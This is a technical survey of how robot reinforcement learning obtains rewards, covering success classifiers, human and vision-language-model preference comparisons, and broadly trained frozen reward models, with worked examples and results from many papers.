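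### Success classifiers since 2024

Later systems for training physical robots have mostly kept the success classifier but dropped the loop that refits it during training. The *SERL* package includes VICE, for example, but its experiments with image-based rewards used a plain binary classifier. The two tasks in those experiments were routing a cable into a clip and moving an object between two bins, and the policies succeeded in all 100 test trials of each.

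*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor called HIL-SERL, in which a person can take over the controls while the policy trains. Before the policy trains, an operator builds the classifier's training set by steering the robot for about five minutes and collecting roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. The classifier is usually more than 95% accurate on test images. If it makes mistakes, the operator may collect extra examples.

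HIL-SERL's *Training on Franka Arm Walkthrough* has the operator correct the classifier before policy training starts. Every recorded moment counts as a failure unless the operator holds down the space bar. After training the classifier, the operator records 20 demonstrations of the task, and the classifier decides when each one has succeeded. If it ends a demonstration too early or misses a success, the guide recommends collecting more images of that mistake over adjusting the threshold for success.

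This repair is manual and relies on someone noticing the mistake. Demonstrations reveal only the false positives that lie along the operator's path to the real goal. A policy that explores for an hour may find others.

While the policy trains, the operator corrects its actions but does not update the classifier. The guide advises stepping in when the policy keeps repeating a wrong behaviour. Half of every training batch also comes from demonstrations and earlier interventions. Both measures probably keep the policy away from many false positives. HIL-SERL's policies reached 100% success on every task, most of them within two and a half hours, so a classifier that nobody updates can be good enough under close supervision. The result doesn't show how well the same classifier would work if the robot practised alone.

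Other recent systems follow the same order. *PAKT* freezes its classifier before policy learning starts. In *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)*, a guide to the RLinf software package, the operator presses one key to label a frame as a success and another to label it as a failure, and the script stops once it has enough of each. For tasks with a fixed end position, the guide also offers an automatic version that labels each frame by whether the arm has reached that position. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) use SERL to train a robot on insertion tasks. They adapt a progress estimator to each task with demonstrations and annotated failures, then freeze it during policy learning.

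A classifier with a small error rate on test images can still reward many failed rollouts. Suppose it mislabels 1% of failure images as successes, and a failed rollout contains 100 images. If the errors were independent, 63% of failed rollouts would include at least one false success, which could end the rollout with a reward. Errors on neighbouring images tend to occur together, so the real share would be lower, but the accuracy per image still understates how often failed rollouts could be rewarded.

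In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead train the classifier while the policy is still learning, using successes that an operator confirms as they happen. They point out that an operator's later confirmations reveal some of a fixed classifier's errors but don't correct them. In their system, the confirmed frame becomes a positive and every other frame becomes a provisional negative, even if the classifier has just rewarded it. The classifier's own predictions therefore never become positive labels, which prevents it from reinforcing its own mistakes. This is nearly the labelling scheme of VICE-RAQ, except that the operator volunteers the positives and no algorithm selects images to ask about.

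Several safeguards limit the damage from a bad update:

- The classifier can give a reward only after its output has stayed above a high threshold for several frames in a row.
- During refitting, a penalty discourages outputs that differ from those of the original classifier.
- An updated classifier goes into use only if it passes an accuracy test on held-out frames, and even then the weights change gradually.

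The first safeguard removes brief errors but does little against a policy that has learned to hold a pose the reward model wrongly scores as success. Zhang and colleagues also leave stored rewards unchanged, unlike Singh and colleagues, so mistaken rewards from before an update stay in the replay buffer.

The tests covered six tasks and two kinds of robot arm, with changes in lighting. After each change, the updated classifier agreed again with the operator's confirmations, while a fixed one still agreed poorly. This supports refitting when the scene changes, which is a different problem from exploitation. Agreement with the operator is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because the operator may confirm some successes late or not at all.

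A single-robot baseline in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses no reward classifier. Operators label the outcome of the robot's attempts, and the policy receives a reward of 1 when an attempt succeeds. They also take over during difficult parts of the task for 5 to 10 attempts at a time, then go back to labelling. The policy has no reward model to exploit, but a person has to judge every attempt.

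None of these newer systems appears to use the highest-score rule, perhaps because an operator is present. Singh and colleagues designed the rule for a person who looks at one image every few minutes and otherwise leaves the robot alone. An operator who is already watching, ready to take over the controls, sees most false successes as they happen and doesn't need an algorithm to find them. The rule is still clearly useful when a robot practises unattended or when one person is responsible for many robots.

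## The case for asking people to compare behaviours throughout training

A success classifier gives the same reward to a robot that sets a plate down gently and a robot that drops it into place, because both end with the plate on the table. For *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to lay a table. Policies that learned from success alone put the items in the right places but often dropped the plates. A person who watches two videos and picks the better one can weigh care, speed and smoothness as well as the outcome, so comparisons can teach a robot how to carry out a task.

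People also seem to compare behaviours more consistently than they score them. Christiano and colleagues found this especially with simulated robots. In a user study for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated attempts by simulated robots and often gave different ratings to attempts that had earned about the same true reward. Even so, training on their ratings worked only slightly worse than training on simulated ratings.

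Daniel and colleagues chose ratings because a comparison gives only one bit of information. To test whether the extra information helps, Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model to exact total rewards instead of comparisons. On simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, even though the exact rewards contained no human error. This is probably because rewards vary widely in scale, which makes the exact numbers hard for a network to fit. In Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

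### Turning choices into rewards

The formula that predicts a person's choice from the total rewards of two clips, P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)), is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Totals of 2 and 1 give P = 0.73. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss

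−[*y* log P + (1 − *y*) log(1 − P)],

where *y* is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and 0.5 if they called it a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second. The push on the gap between R₁ and R₂ is proportional to *y* − P, which is 0.27 for the expected answer and −0.73 for the surprising one. An answer that contradicts the model therefore changes it nearly three times as much as one that agrees.

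Comparisons are informative even when every rollout fails. Early in training, a yes-or-no question about success nearly always gets a "no", but a person can still prefer a gripper that touches the drawer handle to one that waves in the air. But a preference doesn't show whether the robot succeeded in either clip.

An answer also applies to a whole clip, and the loss depends only on each clip's total predicted reward. The network has to infer from many comparisons which moments led to the preference, and it can get this wrong. In the table-laying task, Torne and colleagues trained one reward model on overall preferences between full rollouts. In a rollout they examined, the predicted reward rose sharply near the end, when the robot wasn't completing any part of the task. A policy trained to maximise that reward could exploit the spike.

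### The 2017 method

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to answer most of their queries. Each contractor read a short description of the task, then watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds. They could choose a clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell", in which case the algorithm discarded the pair. Answers took three to five seconds on average.

With 700 human answers per task, Christiano and colleagues' method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks, although each human result comes from a single training run. With 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward, the policies did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. They suggest this was because the learned reward gave credit earlier, for behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

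Human answers clearly beat scripted ones on a task with a four-legged robot. The contractors' instructions put standing upright ahead of speed, which turned out to guide the policy well. The researchers also taught behaviours that had no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers given in less than an hour.

People sometimes press the wrong key even when the right answer is obvious, so the method assumes that 10% of answers are random. This changes the prediction for totals of 2 and 1 from 0.73 to 0.71 and caps all predictions at 0.95. Without the cap, one mistaken answer about a very unequal pair could produce a very large loss and distort the reward.

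Matching these results with single frames instead of clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, so the researchers used the shortest clips that people could compare without spending most of their time working out the situation.

The reward model received images only in the Atari games. For the simulated robots, it was a small network that received the robot's state from the simulator, while the contractors watched video.

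### How PEBBLE works

Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which cope better with a changing reward but need a great deal of experience. Lee and colleagues designed PEBBLE to use soft actor-critic in the same kind of loop:

1. **Explore without a task.** For the first 10,000 steps, the policy earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states.
2. **Ask for preferences.** At regular intervals, the algorithm selects pairs of clips and the teacher picks the better clip in each.
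3. **Refit the reward.** An ensemble of three reward networks trains on the answers collected so far, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Each network's output stays between −1 and 1.
4. **Relabel the replay buffer.** The refitted ensemble recomputes the reward of every stored step.
5. **Train the policy.** Soft actor-critic trains on the relabelled buffer and adds new experience until the next round of queries.

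The first step addresses a problem with early queries. An untrained policy makes the robot twitch at random, and a person has little basis for preferring one clip of twitching to another. PEBBLE therefore starts by raising the entropy of the visited states, a measure of how widely they are spread. Computing this entropy exactly is impractical, so the algorithm finds the *k*-th closest stored state to the current one and uses

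exploration reward = log(distance to that state).

A distance of 0.1 gives a reward of −2.3 and a distance of 2 gives 0.7, so the policy learns to leave crowded regions. By the time the teacher answers the first query, the clips show more varied and coherent movements.

### Why stored rewards need relabelling

Soft actor-critic trains a second network, the critic, on stored steps to estimate each action's total future reward, and adjusts the policy towards actions with high estimates.

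Suppose the buffer contains 5,000 visits to a false positive. The robot made 4,500 of them while the reward model scored that state at 0.9, and 500 after refitting had lowered the score to −0.2. If the buffer keeps the original rewards, they average 0.79, so the critic would continue to value the state almost as highly as before. Relabelling sets all 5,000 rewards to −0.2. The critic still needs some training to revise its estimates, but all the stored rewards for that state now match the refitted model.

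The human answers don't need the same treatment. A person's preference for one clip over another stays valid when the clips' scores change, so the reward model can keep training on old comparisons.

When Lee and colleagues tested relabelling on a four-legged walking task with 1,400 scripted answers, it improved performance significantly, and exploration before training improved performance further. In *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) call the computation needed for relabelling PEBBLE's main limitation. Relabelling takes modest computation when a small network processes a few dozen numbers per step, but much more with a visual reward model, which has to process every stored image again after each refit. Computing rewards only when the policy trains on them, as Singh and colleagues do, avoids processing images that training never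 uses.

### Choosing which clips to compare

Lee and colleagues compared three ways of selecting pairs. Uniform sampling picks them at random. Disagreement sampling, the rule from the 2017 method, favours pairs on which the reward models disagree. Entropy sampling picks pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50%.

The table below gives the probability that each of three reward models assigns to the first clip winning, for three made-up pairs.

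| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Entropy of the average prediction | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit | none |
| B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 bit | high |
| C | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.14 bits | very low |

Entropy sampling gives pairs A and B the same score, but the clips in pair A may be equally good, and asking about them would then waste a query. Disagreement sampling picks pair B, where an answer would show that at least one model is wrong.

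Neither rule would pick pair C. This is a weakness when the aim is to stop exploitation, because the first clip could be a false positive that all three models confidently rank above a genuine attempt. Singh and colleagues' rule of asking about the highest-scoring image targets this kind of error. Uniform sampling could also find it, and becomes more likely to do so as the policy exploits the error and fills the buffer with similar clips.

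In PEBBLE's experiments, disagreement and entropy sampling both beat uniform sampling on the four-legged walking task. They didn't help on two simpler locomotion tasks and made little difference to closing a drawer or opening a window, but they generally helped on harder manipulation tasks. Christiano and colleagues found that disagreement sampling made performance worse on some tasks. The scripted teachers in these tests never made mistakes, and the tests didn't measure how quickly each sampling method finds a false positive.

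SURF, a successor to PEBBLE, reduces the number of queries by having the reward model label some pairs. According to Abdelkareem and colleagues, it uses the model's predicted preference as a training label whenever the model is confident. For pair C, this would add the mistake to the training data.

Another option is to let people choose what to compare. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an interface for comparing groups of behaviours instead of single pairs. Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning gave feedback for 21 minutes with this interface and 21 minutes with a pairwise one. The resulting policies earned an average true reward of 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but the sample was too small for statistical significance.

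### What PEBBLE achieved

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated locomotion tasks, using 400, 700 or 1,400 scripted answers. With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. They also reimplemented Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer on-policy algorithm, but even with up to 2,100 answers, it fell short of the same algorithm trained on the true reward.

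PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, but these took far more answers, all given by the scripted teacher. The budgets ranged from 2,500 to 10,000 answers for closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door and pressing a button, and were 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole.

In separate experiments, the researchers answered the queries themselves, watching one-second clips for at most an hour per behaviour. They used 50 answers to teach a cart to swing a pole, 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg, and 50 to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for their backflip, though the two demonstrations weren't a controlled comparison.

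In the best-known of these experiments, the benchmark's hand-written reward gave a simulated two-legged robot, the Walker, the maximum score for moving along on one leg. With 200 human answers in place of that reward, the Walker learned to walk on both legs. A classifier that only checks whether the robot has reached its destination couldn't have distinguished the two gaits. The experiment shows that human comparisons can correct a flaw in an engineered reward, but it doesn't show how PEBBLE deals with false positives in a learned one.

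PEBBLE's reward model took the simulator's state and the robot's action as input, and only the human teachers watched video. A network that receives a mug's exact position can't be misled by the camera angle into mistaking a mug in front of a coaster for one on top of it. The results therefore support learning from comparisons, but they are weak evidence that comparisons can correct a visual reward model.

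### Letting a vision-language model answer

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun et al., 2024) extends PEBBLE to images and replaces the human teacher with a vision-language model. At regular intervals, the algorithm draws random pairs of images from the policy's experience. The vision-language model first describes both images and how they differ with respect to a written goal, such as "to open the drawer". In response to a second prompt, it says which image is closer to the goal, and the algorithm discards the pair if the model can't tell. The algorithm then trains an ensemble of three image-based reward networks on the answers and relabels the whole buffer.

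The method did better than every other image-based reward tested on seven simulated tasks, including folding cloth and straightening a rope. On six of them, it matched or beat answers based on the benchmark's own reward function. One of the other methods used the same vision-language model to give scores between 0 and 1 instead of comparisons, and it did worse on every task. For opening a drawer, most of the scores were 0, so the reward network learned to output 0 for everything. Comparing seems to be easier than scoring for these models, as it is for people.

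The set-up avoided some difficulties of a real camera. Wang and colleagues made the robot transparent in the images of the three Meta-World tasks, so the gripper could not hide the object. They also started the gripper close to its target. The policy learned from the simulator's state, and only the reward model used images.

Using single images also weakens the original case for comparisons, because an image of a plate on a table doesn't show whether the robot dropped it. *RL-VLM-F* learns which states are closer to the goal, as a progress estimator does, but it can't learn to prefer careful movement.

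### Pairs that look too similar

A vision-language model often can't choose between two similar images. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on pairs of frames from the same demonstration. When the frames were one to five steps apart, the models declined to answer 76% of the time, and only 61.5% of the answers they gave were correct. When the frames were more than 30 steps apart, they declined 28% of the time, and 99.7% of their answers were correct.

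SPEAR therefore trains a small network to predict whether the vision-language model will give an answer. It scores each pair by

chance of an answer × expected information.

The expected information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. In the made-up table above, it is zero for pair A and about 0.35 bits for pair B. If pair B has a 30% chance of getting an answer, its score is 0.11. A pair worth 0.2 bits with a 90% chance scores 0.18, so SPEAR would ask about that pair first.

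The system also starts training with a different reward, a simple program that a vision-language model writes using measurable distances, such as the distance from the gripper to the handle. The policy trains on this program until it stops improving, then switches to the reward learned from comparisons. After the switch, the system sometimes hands control to a random policy for a while to keep exploring.

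Wu and colleagues compared SPEAR with other methods on six Meta-World tasks, with five runs per method. Text2Reward trains only on a reward program written by a model. PEBBLE received answers from a scripted teacher that knew the true reward. The table shows success rates in percent over the last tenth of training.

| Task | Text2Reward | PEBBLE | RL-VLM-F | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 34.8 | 10.0 | 33.9 | 86.4 |
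| Close a drawer | 95.8 | 88.1 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Press a button | 53.7 | 41.2 | 17.9 | 67.0 |
| Push a ball into a goal | 8.9 | 91.0 | 75.4 | 95.1 |
| Close a door | 99.8 | 73.0 | 95.7 | 100.0 |
| Open a window | 87.7 | 5.3 | 69.2 | 84.9 |
| Average | 63.4 | 51.4 | 65.1 | 88.9 |

PEBBLE probably scored low partly because it received few comparisons. The schedule allowed 40 per 10,000 steps, or 4,000 in a million steps, whereas Lee and colleagues had used at least 25,000 for a drawer-opening task.

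SPEAR's lead comes from both of its additions. With the reward program switched off, it reached 30% success at opening a drawer after 960 queries, compared with 1,640 for RL-VLM-F. The number of usable answers was almost the same, 676 against 729, so most of the reduction came from asking fewer questions that got no answer. In an ablation with simulated answers, success was 24.8% without the reward program and the extra exploration and 88.3% with both, so good comparisons were of limited use until the policy produced behaviour worth comparing.

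Avoiding similar pairs has a drawback that these experiments don't measure. If the policy exploits the reward model by leaving the mug just in front of the coaster, the most useful comparison is between an image of that and one of the mug on the coaster. A vision-language model is likely to decline that comparison or get it wrong, and SPEAR is designed to avoid such comparisons.

Wu and colleagues also ran the whole loop on a physical robot, Mobile ALOHA, with one arm and a fixed side camera. A vision-language model on a local computer answered 20 queries after every ten attempts. The robot learned to open a drawer after 720 comparisons, open a window after 660 and push a ball after 500. At about one second per step, each task took 3.5 to 5 hours of movement, and a person had to reset the objects after each attempt. The loop can run on real images in a reasonable time. However, Wu and colleagues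 report when training converged but give no success rates for the robot, and they tested no other method on it.

### Correcting a reward that already exists

Comparisons can also correct a reward instead of building one from nothing. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) add a learned correction to a prior reward that stays fixed:

reward = prior reward + learned correction.

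The prior can be a hand-written formula, a program written by a language model or a reward learned from demonstrations. Only the correction is learned from preferences, using a loop based on PEBBLE. On a button-pressing task, training a demonstration-based reward further on preferences stalled at 20% success, while keeping the same reward fixed and adding a correction reached 100%. Cao and colleagues attribute the stall to the abrupt change in the network's training objective.

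Two of their eight simulated tasks used images. On those two, all three kinds of prior beat PEBBLE, and the prior learned from demonstrations came close to the true reward, probably because it also supplied a trained image-processing network. Policies trained this way in simulation then worked on a physical Franka arm, but the reward model was not refitted on the arm.

The correction always lies between −1 and 1, so it can close a gap of at most 2 between two states. If the prior scored a false positive at 2.5 and a real success at 0.4, even the largest corrections would leave the false positive ahead, at 1.5 against 1.4. The limit keeps noisy answers from ruining a good prior, but it also keeps accurate answers from fully correcting a prior that is badly wrong.

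*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) makes learning from images easier in another way, by giving the reward model the output of a pretrained image network instead of raw pixels. The early results were promising.

### People comparing videos of a real robot

The experiments of Torne and colleagues come closest to the original idea, because people compared full videos of a physical robot and the reward model used camera images. People found it hard to give a single overall preference. For example, in a task where the robot had to move toast from a tray to a plate, one rollout might use the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another might use the spatula but drop the toast.

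In their method, people give a separate preference on each quality that matters, such as speed, hygiene or the placement of the toast. In the toast task, annotators could name these qualities themselves. The reward model takes a video and the name of a quality, outputs a score for that quality, and trains with the Bradley-Terry loss. After each round, the latest policy produces new rollouts, people compare them, and both the reward model and the policy train again.

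The qualities people named changed as the robot improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, they first judged whether each fold happened, then judged wrinkles and alignment. This is a good argument for collecting comparisons throughout training, since asking about wrinkles before the robot could fold would not be very informative.

The robot learned four tasks, using between 239 and 325 compared pairs for each. In 20 test rollouts per method and task, its average performance was 38 percentage points above that of the next best method. Asking several questions about each pair was also efficient, because each judgment took a little over half as long as a single overall preference. Annotators gave about 1,500 of these judgments on 295 pairs of toast videos.

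The way the policy used the scores may explain part of the result. In a simulated task of placing two objects, the full method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% when using overall preferences and the same number of labels. That difference is within the margin of error. When Torne and colleagues kept the detailed reward model but averaged its scores and trained the policy by a different method, success fell to 18%.

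Their policy also has fewer opportunities to exploit the reward model than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. It learns to imitate recorded rollouts, each labelled with its scores, and at test time the operator asks for high scores. Training doesn't search for new states that would raise the reward, though a recorded false positive could still get a high score and be imitated. The results are strong evidence that comparisons can teach a real robot how to do a task, but weaker evidence that they stop a policy from exploiting its reward model.

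### Preferences that bypass the reward model

Some recent methods use preferences to train the policy directly. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) does this with answers from a vision-language model. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) get preferences from an operator who takes over the controls of a Franka arm. Each takeover counts as a preference for the operator's action over the one the policy had proposed. Training moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from the proposed one, but less strongly once the policy's action looks as good as the operator's.

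In one task, the arm has to press a bell from above. Without the operator's preferences, the policy tended to rush and slide sideways near the bell, which could tip it over. With them, it learned a safer approach. The reward still comes from a separate success classifier, which the preferences don't change. They can steer the policy away from behaviour that the classifier wrongly counts as success, but the classifier will still reward that behaviour.

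## The case for a broadly trained reward model that stays fixed

Most of the methods described so far need a new set of success examples or human answers for each task, such as opening a drawer or folding a cloth. On a rival view, researchers should instead train one large reward model on videos of many robots doing many tasks, give it a written instruction for the task at hand, and leave its weights fixed while the policy trains. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOREWARD*, argue that reinforcement learning on real robots has been severely limited by the need for a person to label attempts or hand-write a reward, a need that a general reward model would remove.

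A fixed reward model also gives the policy a stable target. It scores a given rollout the same way throughout training, so stored rewards never go out of date. Engineers can measure the model's accuracy once, before any robot moves. In simulation, Lee and colleagues trained policies against reward models of varying accuracy and found that accuracy on held-out rollouts correlated strongly with the policies' eventual success (*r* = 0.83). Most of these reward models were snapshots from different stages of training, though, so the result mainly shows that a fully trained reward model works better than a partly trained one.

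If the weights never change, the reward model has to learn about failures beforehand.

### Making failures out of successful videos

RoboReward gets most of its data from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. Nearly all the demonstrations succeed, so Lee and colleagues create failure examples from the successful videos, without filming anything new.

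The first technique keeps the video and changes the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot shows partial progress under the instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, since the robot did move the pepper, but no progress under the instruction to clean the pot. Language models generate the new instructions from a description of the video, and a vision-language model filters out examples whose score doesn't fit. The second technique keeps the instruction and cuts the video short, so that it ends before the robot has finished.

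RoboReward scores video of a whole attempt on a scale from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). Lee and colleagues chose graded scores because their simulated policies improved more slowly with a learned yes-or-no reward. They also added rollouts from RoboArena, a project in which people run various policies on real robots and score the results. These rollouts include failures that the policies produced themselves.

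The researchers trained the smaller of their two models (4 billion weights) on three versions of the data to see what the manufactured failures contribute. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and correct scores, so lower is better.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena rollouts only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
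| Without any manufactured failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on manufactured failures greatly reduced error on the whole benchmark but made almost no difference on RoboArena, the only part where policies produced the failures. Much of the rest consists of failures manufactured by the same process, which favours a model trained on them. The results also fit Lee and colleagues' interpretation that RoboArena's failures alone can't teach a model to judge other robots and scenes, because RoboArena uses a single type of robot.

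The larger model, with 8 billion weights, then supplied the reward on a physical arm for two tasks it had not seen in training. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, and success at pulling out a drawer rose from 10% to 80%. When a person judged every attempt instead, the policies reached 75% and 90%. With 20 test trials per policy, two equally good policies would show a gap as large as the one on the monkey task about 19% of the time. Policies trained with the reward model, which had no labels for either task, therefore did nearly as well as those trained with human judgments on the drawer and perhaps somewhat worse on the monkey.

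### Learning from failed attempts

Real failures are hard to use as training data for a progress estimator. The frames of a successful video can be labelled by time alone, but in a failed attempt the robot may approach a cup, knock it away and approach it again, so someone would have to label the progress frame by frame. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training the model on comparisons in which a successful attempt ranks above a failed attempt at the same task, so the failed attempt needs no score of its own.

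Their dataset has over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including many failed attempts. Robometer learns progress from the successful ones and also learns to pick the better of two videos. The pairs need no human answers, because the researchers build them in ways that settle which video is better:

1. **Success against failure.** Both videos have the same instruction, and the successful one wins.
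2. **Right task against wrong task.** The instruction belongs to only one of the videos. The other loses, and its progress target is zero throughout.
3. **Forward against reversed.** One video is a successful attempt, and the other is the same attempt with part of it played backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

Liang and colleagues tested the model on 976 new recordings from three institutions. They measured how well its scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation. A model trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding manufactured comparisons, without any failed attempts, raised this to 0.54, and adding the failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The manufactured comparisons therefore accounted for more of the improvement than the real failures did. In a separate ablation, leaving out the reversed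 videos reduced performance the most.

In the main policy-learning test, a Franka arm had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. A pretrained policy succeeded 20% of the time. After about 40 minutes of reinforcement learning, the success rate was 85% with Robometer and 55% with the smaller RoboReward model. The reward model's output also determined when an attempt counted as a success and should end, so a person only had to reset the objects.

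Liang and colleagues counted how often each model was right when it declared a success during this training.

| Reward model | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 |

RoboReward often gave the maximum score of 5 when the robot had handled an object other than the bowl. This is surprising, because training on wrong instructions should teach a model to detect that mistake. The training on manufactured examples evidently didn't transfer to this cluttered table.

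A second task shows how such errors affect a policy. The robot had to put a toy corn cob into a pot and then put the lid on. The pretrained policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, but RoboReward often scored this as a success, so the robot moved on to the lid. After training with RoboReward, the policy often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate was still 20%. With Robometer, the success rate reached 70%.

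The counts may not be directly comparable because they appear to come from separate training runs. If so, the two models judged different rollouts, and some of RoboReward's 45 errors may have occurred because the policy had learned to trigger them. The table also omits the successes each model missed. Eighteen correct calls out of 18 are statistically compatible with an error rate as high as 19%. Robometer can also be exploited on other tasks, as Luo and colleagues found when their simulated arm learned to open the wrong drawer. Liang and colleagues themselves warn that the model may miss rare or subtle failures and can't detect a weak grip until the object visibly slips.

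### Training against frozen weights

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rely on broad data without deliberately adding failures. They take 11 evenly spaced frames from each video in 24 datasets and label each frame by its position, from 0.0 at the start to 1.0 at the end. They use these labels to train three separate reward models. One estimates progress, one judges whether the task is complete, and one picks which of two frames is closer to the goal.

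All three stay frozen while a policy trains in simulation with an on-policy algorithm. Querying the progress model takes about a third of a second, which is too slow to do at every step, so the system queries it every ten steps and reuses the score in between.

The starting policy, trained by imitation, already succeeded 55.6% of the time. The table shows success rates after about 768,000 steps of further training.

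| Reward during training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion weights | 53.4% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 58.9% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

The progress model improved the policy about two thirds as much as the simulator's own reward did. But the improvements are small, each figure comes from a single trained policy, and repeated evaluations of the same policy typically varied by one to three points, so the ranking of the reward models could easily change with another round of training. Adding the three models' rewards together gave 55.3%, no better than the starting policy.

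Wu and colleagues also checked whether the frozen progress model became less accurate as the policy changed, as would be expected if the policy were exploiting it. They compared the model's scores with the simulator's on 80 rollouts. The model ordered 80% of pairs correctly on rollouts from the starting policy and 93% on rollouts from the trained one. They attribute the increase to the trained policy spending more time in successful and nearly successful states. This result supports using fixed reward models, but the policy's success rate had risen by only three points, so training may not have gone far enough to expose the model's worst errors.

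On physical robots, the researchers used the progress model to select data for imitation. They recorded 60 rollouts per task, repeated the best ones in the training set, truncated promising ones shortly after their highest score and discarded the rest. Success rates rose on all four tasks, by 12 to 80 percentage points. The largest gain was in pulling a tissue out of a box, from 8% to 88%. However, the policy learned from one fixed batch of rollouts, so it had little opportunity to find the progress model's false positives.

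### Tuning the instruction

A frozen model's judgments can still change if the instruction changes. Gumbsch and colleagues, whose vision-language model accepted a nut that the arm had merely picked up, use this to reduce false positives before the policy trains. Their method, Demo2Reward, needs between 3 and 10 demonstrations of the task:

1. Cut each demonstration into clips that all begin at the first frame and end at successively later ones. A person's labels show which clips end in success.
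2. Have the reward model judge every clip under the current instruction.
3. Show a second vision-language model some of the mistakes and ask it to rewrite the instruction.
4. Keep the new instruction if it scores better, and repeat 100 times.

The score for an instruction is

share of failures recognised + 0.01 × share of successes recognised.

The score adds the fraction of unfinished clips the model rejects to 0.01 times the fraction of successes it accepts, so rejecting failures counts a hundred times as much as accepting successes. In a task where the robot moves a can, the original instruction led the model to accept every success but also 26.1% of the unfinished clips, for a score of 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. With the best instruction, the model accepted 68.8% of the successes and none of the unfinished clips, for a score of 1.007. An instruction that made the model reject everything would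 score 1.000, and a search that reaches such an instruction rarely finds a better one. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run the search several times from different starting points and keep the best result.

Missing almost a third of the successes is a high price, but probably worth paying to remove errors that the policy could exploit.

The improved instructions mostly spell out what success looks like, for example that a mug must be "fully under the coffee machine". One instruction works better because it calls a blue stick red, which Gumbsch and colleagues think matches how the model perceives the scene.

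On four simulated Meta-World tasks, policies trained with Demo2Reward beat those trained with every other vision-language reward in the comparison, by up to 40%. Policies trained with RoboReward learned none of the four tasks. On a physical arm learning to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward matched a hand-made success check after about 100 attempts, averaged over three training runs. The original instruction gave a success rate about 20% lower.

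This approach gives up part of the original promise because somebody has to demonstrate each task and label the demonstrations. The only failures in its data are successful attempts that haven't finished yet, so the data never includes mistakes such as a lid landing beside the pot. The false-positive rate of zero applies only to the clips used in the search, and a policy can produce failures that look quite different from those clips.

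### Whether manufactured failures are realistic enough

Tian and colleagues think this blind spot affects reward models in general. A policy's failures build on one another. For example, a robot grips a cup slightly off centre, the cup tilts, the camera shows something the policy has rarely seen, and the next action makes matters worse. ReWind, one of the three models they tested, uses altered recordings of competent robots as negatives, and these can't reproduce such compounding errors. The same objection applies to RoboReward's manufactured failures. These are videos of competent robots that were either cut short or relabelled with a different task, so they are unlikely to show a spilled cup.

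Their evidence is the comparison with human judges mentioned at the start, which used RoboArena rollouts. The three models ordered pairs of rollouts fairly well on picking and placing but did little better than guessing on tool use. Accuracy on pouring and turning objects fell in between, in the low to mid 0.60s. In a separate video, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards.

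They then tested whether real failures help, using a reward model called GVL. It is a general vision-language model with a suitable prompt, so the researchers could add examples to the prompt without any retraining:

- Written descriptions of common failures made little or no difference.
- Descriptions with videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, but did not help on tool use.
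- Adding a reward for each moment of the failed video improved accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

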